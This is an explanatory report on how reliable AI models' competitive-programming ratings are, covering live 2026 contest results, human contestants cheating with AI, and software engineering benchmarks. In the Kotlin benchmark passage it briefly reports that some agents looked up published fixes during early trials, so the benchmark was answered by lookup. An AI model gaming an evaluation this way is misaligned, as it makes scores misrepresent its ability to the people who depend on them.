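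These figures are a warning about small tests, but they don't give a margin of error for the ratings of o3 or DeepSeek-V4. *When Elo Lies* emphasises the largest differences it found, and only three of its 37 contests are Division 1, the kind that OpenAI and DeepSeek mainly use. Language models wrote most of its 13,691 test cases, about 53 per problem. As the paper acknowledges, an incorrect program could pass them and raise a model's rating.

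CodeElo, the benchmark from Quan and colleagues, submits programs to Codeforces itself, so models face the same hidden tests as people. *When Elo Lies* used its own tests because Codeforces limits automated submissions. CodeElo also averages performance ratings over six months of contests. If ratings from individual contests had a standard deviation of 300 points, averaging 12 contests would give a standard error of about 87 points, and averaging 50 would give about 42. Averaging more contests does not correct for a choice that shifts all the ratings in the same direction, such as allowing ten submissions instead of one.

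### What makes two ratings comparable?

To judge whether two ratings are comparable, a reader needs to know:

- which contests the developer used, with their dates and divisions, and when all of the model's training data ended;
- the model's reasoning setting and whether it could run code or search the web;
- how many programs it wrote for each problem, how the developer chose which to submit, and in what order;
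- whether Codeforces or the developer judged the programs, and with which tests;
- how the developer accounted for time;
- how it turned the results into a rating and combined the contests;
- how many times it repeated the test and how much the rating varied.

OpenAI's account of o3 covers most of this list but gives no margin of error for its 2724 rating. Even with full disclosure, readers can usually tell only that two tests differed, not how many rating points the differences account for. A direct comparison requires running both models on the same contests under the same rules.

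## Do high ratings carry over to live contests and to software engineering?

The biggest doubt about a simulated contest is that the AI system may have trained on its problems. A live contest removes that doubt because the organisers haven't released the problems beforehand. In 2026, AI systems finished ahead of the best human contestants on Codeforces, at the AtCoder World Tour Finals and on the problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics.

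### The live results of 2026

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *GrandCode* that their system placed first in three Codeforces rounds in March, although the site forbids AI entries. It solved every problem in all three.

| Round | Division | Score | Finishing time | Length of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1087 | 2 | 8,334 | 51 min 11 s | 2 h |
| 1088 | 1 and 2 combined | 15,008 | 1 h 40 min 35 s | 2 h 30 min |
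| 1089 | 2 | 9,506 | 56 min 43 s | 2 h 15 min |

GrandCode uses several models built on the open model Qwen 3.5. One suggests a possible fact about the problem, such as a formula for the answer, and the system checks it on small inputs against a slow but reliable program. Another writes the solution, and the system generates test inputs meant to break it. On harder problems, the system also continues training during the contest on the results of its own attempts.

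Two of the three rounds were Division 2, which is for contestants rated up to about 2100. Stronger contestants can enter those rounds unofficially, and the developers say GrandCode beat legendary grandmasters, but its win in the combined round is the better evidence.

AtCoder is a Japanese contest site whose annual finals bring together some of the world's best competitive programmers. In July 2026, OpenAI won both divisions. The heuristic division sets an open-ended optimisation task. An earlier OpenAI model came second in that division in 2025, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organisers chose a task for 2026 that was designed to help humans. Dębiak guessed that people would still have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score.

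The algorithm division is closer to a Codeforces round, though its problems are harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. None of the 12 human finalists solved the third or fifth problem.

Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system typically solved past contests in under an hour. It handled the first three problems of the finals similarly, which suggests that its speed on old problems didn't come from memorised answers. The fourth problem took about three hours. Minaiev said that the last two problems were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen, and that six months earlier OpenAI couldn't have solved most of the five problems.

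*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes an Nvidia system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 olympiad problems, compared with 498.27 for the best human. The system ran during the official contest under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions, but unofficially and without the olympiad's supervision. It used up to 760 GPUs and wrote about 1,800 programs per problem, submitting them in batches of ten and using the scores to guide the next batch. In five later runs with a simpler version of the method, scores ranged from 495.0, just below the best human's, to 545.8.

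### What live results confirm about simulated ratings

The simulated ratings were roughly accurate. In early 2026, models had ratings above 3000, which placed them among the strongest human contestants, and within months AI systems were beating contestants at that level on new problems.

The exact ratings are harder to confirm, because the winners were not the systems that Google and DeepSeek had rated, and a system that always wins has no finite rating. A contestant with Gemini 3 Deep Think's rating of 3455 would have about a 13% chance of finishing ahead of someone rated 3792, the top human rating around April 2026. A system that beats the whole field by a wide margin is probably stronger than a 3455 rating implies.

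Nvidia's results allow one indirect comparison between Codeforces ratings and live performance. On the 2025 olympiad problems, with one program per problem, Nvidia's model as configured for the live run earned 52.8% of the points, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which DeepSeek had rated 3052, earned 55.3%. So a model about as strong as V4-Flash could beat the best olympiad contestant, given enough attempts and feedback. Much of the score depends on the extra attempts, however, which raised an earlier version of Nvidia's model from 304 points to 502 on the 2025 problems.

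OpenAI's o1-ioi had a simulated Codeforces rating of 2214, which put it at the 98th percentile of active users. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, it scored 213 points live at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which put it at the 49th percentile. Both percentiles could be accurate, since countries send their best pupils to the olympiad and an average contestant there is therefore much stronger than an average Codeforces user.

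The submission limit also lowered o1-ioi's score. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, it would have scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. An early version of o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems within the 50-submission limit, but not in the live contest.

### When human contestants use AI

Developers measure their models against human ratings, which contestants distort when they secretly use AI. Codeforces published its *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* on 14 September 2024, the month OpenAI announced o1. Under the rule, contestants may use AI to translate a problem statement or complete minor bits of code, but may not ask it for a solution or for help with a rejected program. In a comment under the announcement, Mirzayanov acknowledged that Codeforces can't strictly enforce all its rules in online contests.

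In the earlier field of 50 people, with ten each at 2400, 2000, 1800, 1600 and 1200, a newcomer who loses to 20 people gets a performance rating of 1931. If five of the people rated 1200 use AI and overtake the newcomer, the newcomer loses to 25 people and gets a performance rating of 1800, which is 131 points lower for the same work. A model in a simulated contest would lose the same amount. The distortion shrinks as the AI users' ratings rise to match their results, but those ratings then reflect the AI's skill as much as the person's.

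In Codeforces Global Round 29, in September 2025, many contestants who had struggled with easier problems solved a hard one in number theory. SirOcylder (2025) complained in *AI has ruined this contest, especially for Div. 1 contestants* that this pushed honest competitors down. One of the organisers replied that they had tested the problems on free and paid AI tools, but not on the €200-a-month ChatGPT plan, which could solve the number theory problem.

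Codeforces removed suspected cheaters from the standings but took longer to correct the ratings. XG0000 (2025) pointed out in *When would delta rating of Global Round 29 re-update?* on 25 September that people with suspicious submissions still had their rating gains. By mid-October, SirOcylder had added a note that the ratings had been rolled back. Algomancer29 (2025) asked in *Recent rating rollbacks* why everyone they knew had lost points.

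Codeforces was still slow to correct ratings in 2026. In *When will the ratings of problems and cheaters be calculated?*, jerrywang0916 (2026) counted 3,462 removed cheaters who still had their rating gains 36 days after Round 1088, the combined round that GrandCode won. The user ink65536 moved from 3141st to 3017th place after Codeforces removed cheaters from its Goodbye 2025 round, which implies that about 4% of the people ahead had been cheating, not counting anyone Codeforces didn't catch.

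Cheaters using AI can place high even against strong competitors. After one Division 1 round, the user DNR wrote that AI had solved at least seven of the problems, enough for a fast cheater to finish in the top four. In October 2025, AtCoder extended its ban on generative AI to the AGC series, its hardest regular online contests, according to its *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement*.

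OpenAI rated o3 on contests that ended in August 2024, before reasoning models were publicly available. Google and DeepSeek used contests from April to November 2025, after the public had gained access to such models. Contestants who used AI without being detected could have lowered the ratings of Deep Think and DeepSeek-V4, either by placing above them or by making hard problems look easier. The size of the effect depends on how many cheaters Codeforces had removed before the developers collected their data.

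### What software engineering adds

Contest problems are short, fully specified and automatically judged, and the contestant never has to maintain the program. Software engineers mostly change existing code, and the person requesting a change may explain only part of what they want. Recent benchmarks and their developers point to several skills that contests hardly test:

- Engineers have to infer what users want, respect constraints that nobody wrote down and anticipate the long-term effects of a change. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists these as weaknesses of current models. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin.
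- They also answer questions about large codebases, write tests and reorganise code without changing what it does. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, in *SWE Atlas*, test these three kinds of work.
- Each company has its own rules and coding conventions, and a mistake can lead to wrong bills or taxes. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses tasks of this kind from companies' private code.

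Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, has withdrawn a claim that people sometimes cite as evidence that contest skill is bad for engineering. He had said in a talk that winning programming contests was a negative factor for performance on the job at Google. He suggested that contest winners were used to producing solutions fast, while the job rewarded more reflective people. He later explained that the correlation had appeared in a small early data set and vanished when Google collected more data.

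Selective hiring could have produced such a correlation even if contest skill did not make people worse at the job. *Berkson's paradox* (2015) illustrates this with applicants who have a contest score and a job score, each from 0 to 100. They are hired if the two scores add up to at least 150. An applicant with a contest score of 60 needs a job score of at least 90 to be hired, while one with a contest score of 100 needs only 50. If the scores are independent and evenly spread among all applicants, their correlation among those hired is −0.5.

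Bartholomew Furrow thinks something like this happened at Google (*No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, 2017). Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's contest, Code Jam, had a physics degree, a good Code Jam result and no experience, and got an internship at the company after one phone interview. Google's data also put the winner of a major contest in the same category as someone who lost a regional one, so it couldn't show how the best contestants performed.

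### Do engineering scores rise with contest ratings?

OpenAI's 2025 paper contains the main evidence that high Codeforces ratings carry over to live contests and software engineering. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues checked by human reviewers. For each issue, a model must change the project's code so that it passes a set of tests. The table compares each gain on this benchmark with the gain in Codeforces rating.

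| Models compared | Gain in Codeforces rating | Gain on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 450 | 8.1 percentage points |
| o1-preview to o1 | 415 | 8.6 percentage points |
| o1 to o3 | 1,051 | 22.8 percentage points |

Each time, SWE-bench scores rose by about two percentage points for every 100-point gain in Codeforces rating. The pattern was less regular on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project-based tasks. The first-attempt success rate was about 10 percentage points higher for o1-preview than for GPT-4o, but o1 improved on o1-preview by only 3 points.

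Each new model had more reinforcement learning than the last, and general improvements in reasoning could have raised both Codeforces ratings and SWE-bench scores. A better test would be to train a model further on contest problems alone and then measure its software engineering performance. OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving o1 this kind of training, but did not report a SWE-bench score for it. Ficek and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply outside competitive programming.

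Training on one set of coding tasks doesn't always help with another. *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* (2026), from the programming tool maker JetBrains, describes models that improved dramatically on the benchmark tasks they were trained on, but often not on other benchmarks, or even on slightly different tasks in the same codebase.

OpenAI has since stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. That also weakens the 2025 evidence, although OpenAI was describing more recent progress.

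Comparing models from different companies avoids some of these problems. In Google's February 2026 comparison, Gemini 3 Pro was rated 2512 on Codeforces and Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 2352, a gap that would give Gemini about a 72% chance of finishing ahead of Opus in a contest. If Opus were better at work in real repositories, a higher rating would not imply better software engineering.

Among newer models from the same companies, Anthropic's does have a large lead on such work. On FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether a change is good enough to merge into a project, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. But establishing a reversal would require scores for the same two models on both kinds of test.

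### Results on private code

In November 2026, JetBrains released a new version of its benchmark for Kotlin, a programming language it created. *The Kotlin Benchmark* describes 70 tasks from public repositories and 30 from the company's private code. Each agent attempted every task three times, with 30 minutes per attempt. In early trials, some agents looked up published fixes, so JetBrains cut off internet access for the public tasks.

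The JetBrains (2026) leaderboard gives only overall scores, but the Russian news site SecurityLab reported some results separately for public and private code. The public scores for the last two models in the table are calculated from their overall and private scores.

| Model | Public code | Private code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.2% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.8% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about 71% | 58.9% |
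| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 64% | 60.0% |

The Claude models' training data may have included the public projects, or even the fixes. The two sets of tasks also differ in kind, since all the private tasks involve backend code but only 20 of the 70 public ones do. If the private tasks were simply harder, though, Gemini's score should have fallen by more than four points. The order on private code is uncertain because there are only 30 tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5.5 differ by two.

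DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a reported Codeforces rating of 3471, higher than all but a handful of humans, yet it failed about four in ten of the private attempts. A model can therefore be near the top of competitive programming and still be unreliable on ordinary backend work. JetBrains doesn't report how human engineers would do in 30 minutes, so the result doesn't show that the model is worse than a typical engineer. On Real-SWE, the best model, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, though that benchmark has only ten tasks.

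### Does AI make developers faster?

Benchmarks test what a model can do by itself, but METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran a trial between February and June 2025 to see whether AI helped people work faster. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

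In a trial with experienced developers, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. OpenAI had announced o3's rating of 2727 before the trial began, so contest results at the time were a poor guide to how much AI tools would help experienced developers. However, the trial didn't test o3 itself.

METR (2026) reported a second study, begun in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for people who had taken part in the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those were probably the people and tasks that AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speed-up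 was likely larger.
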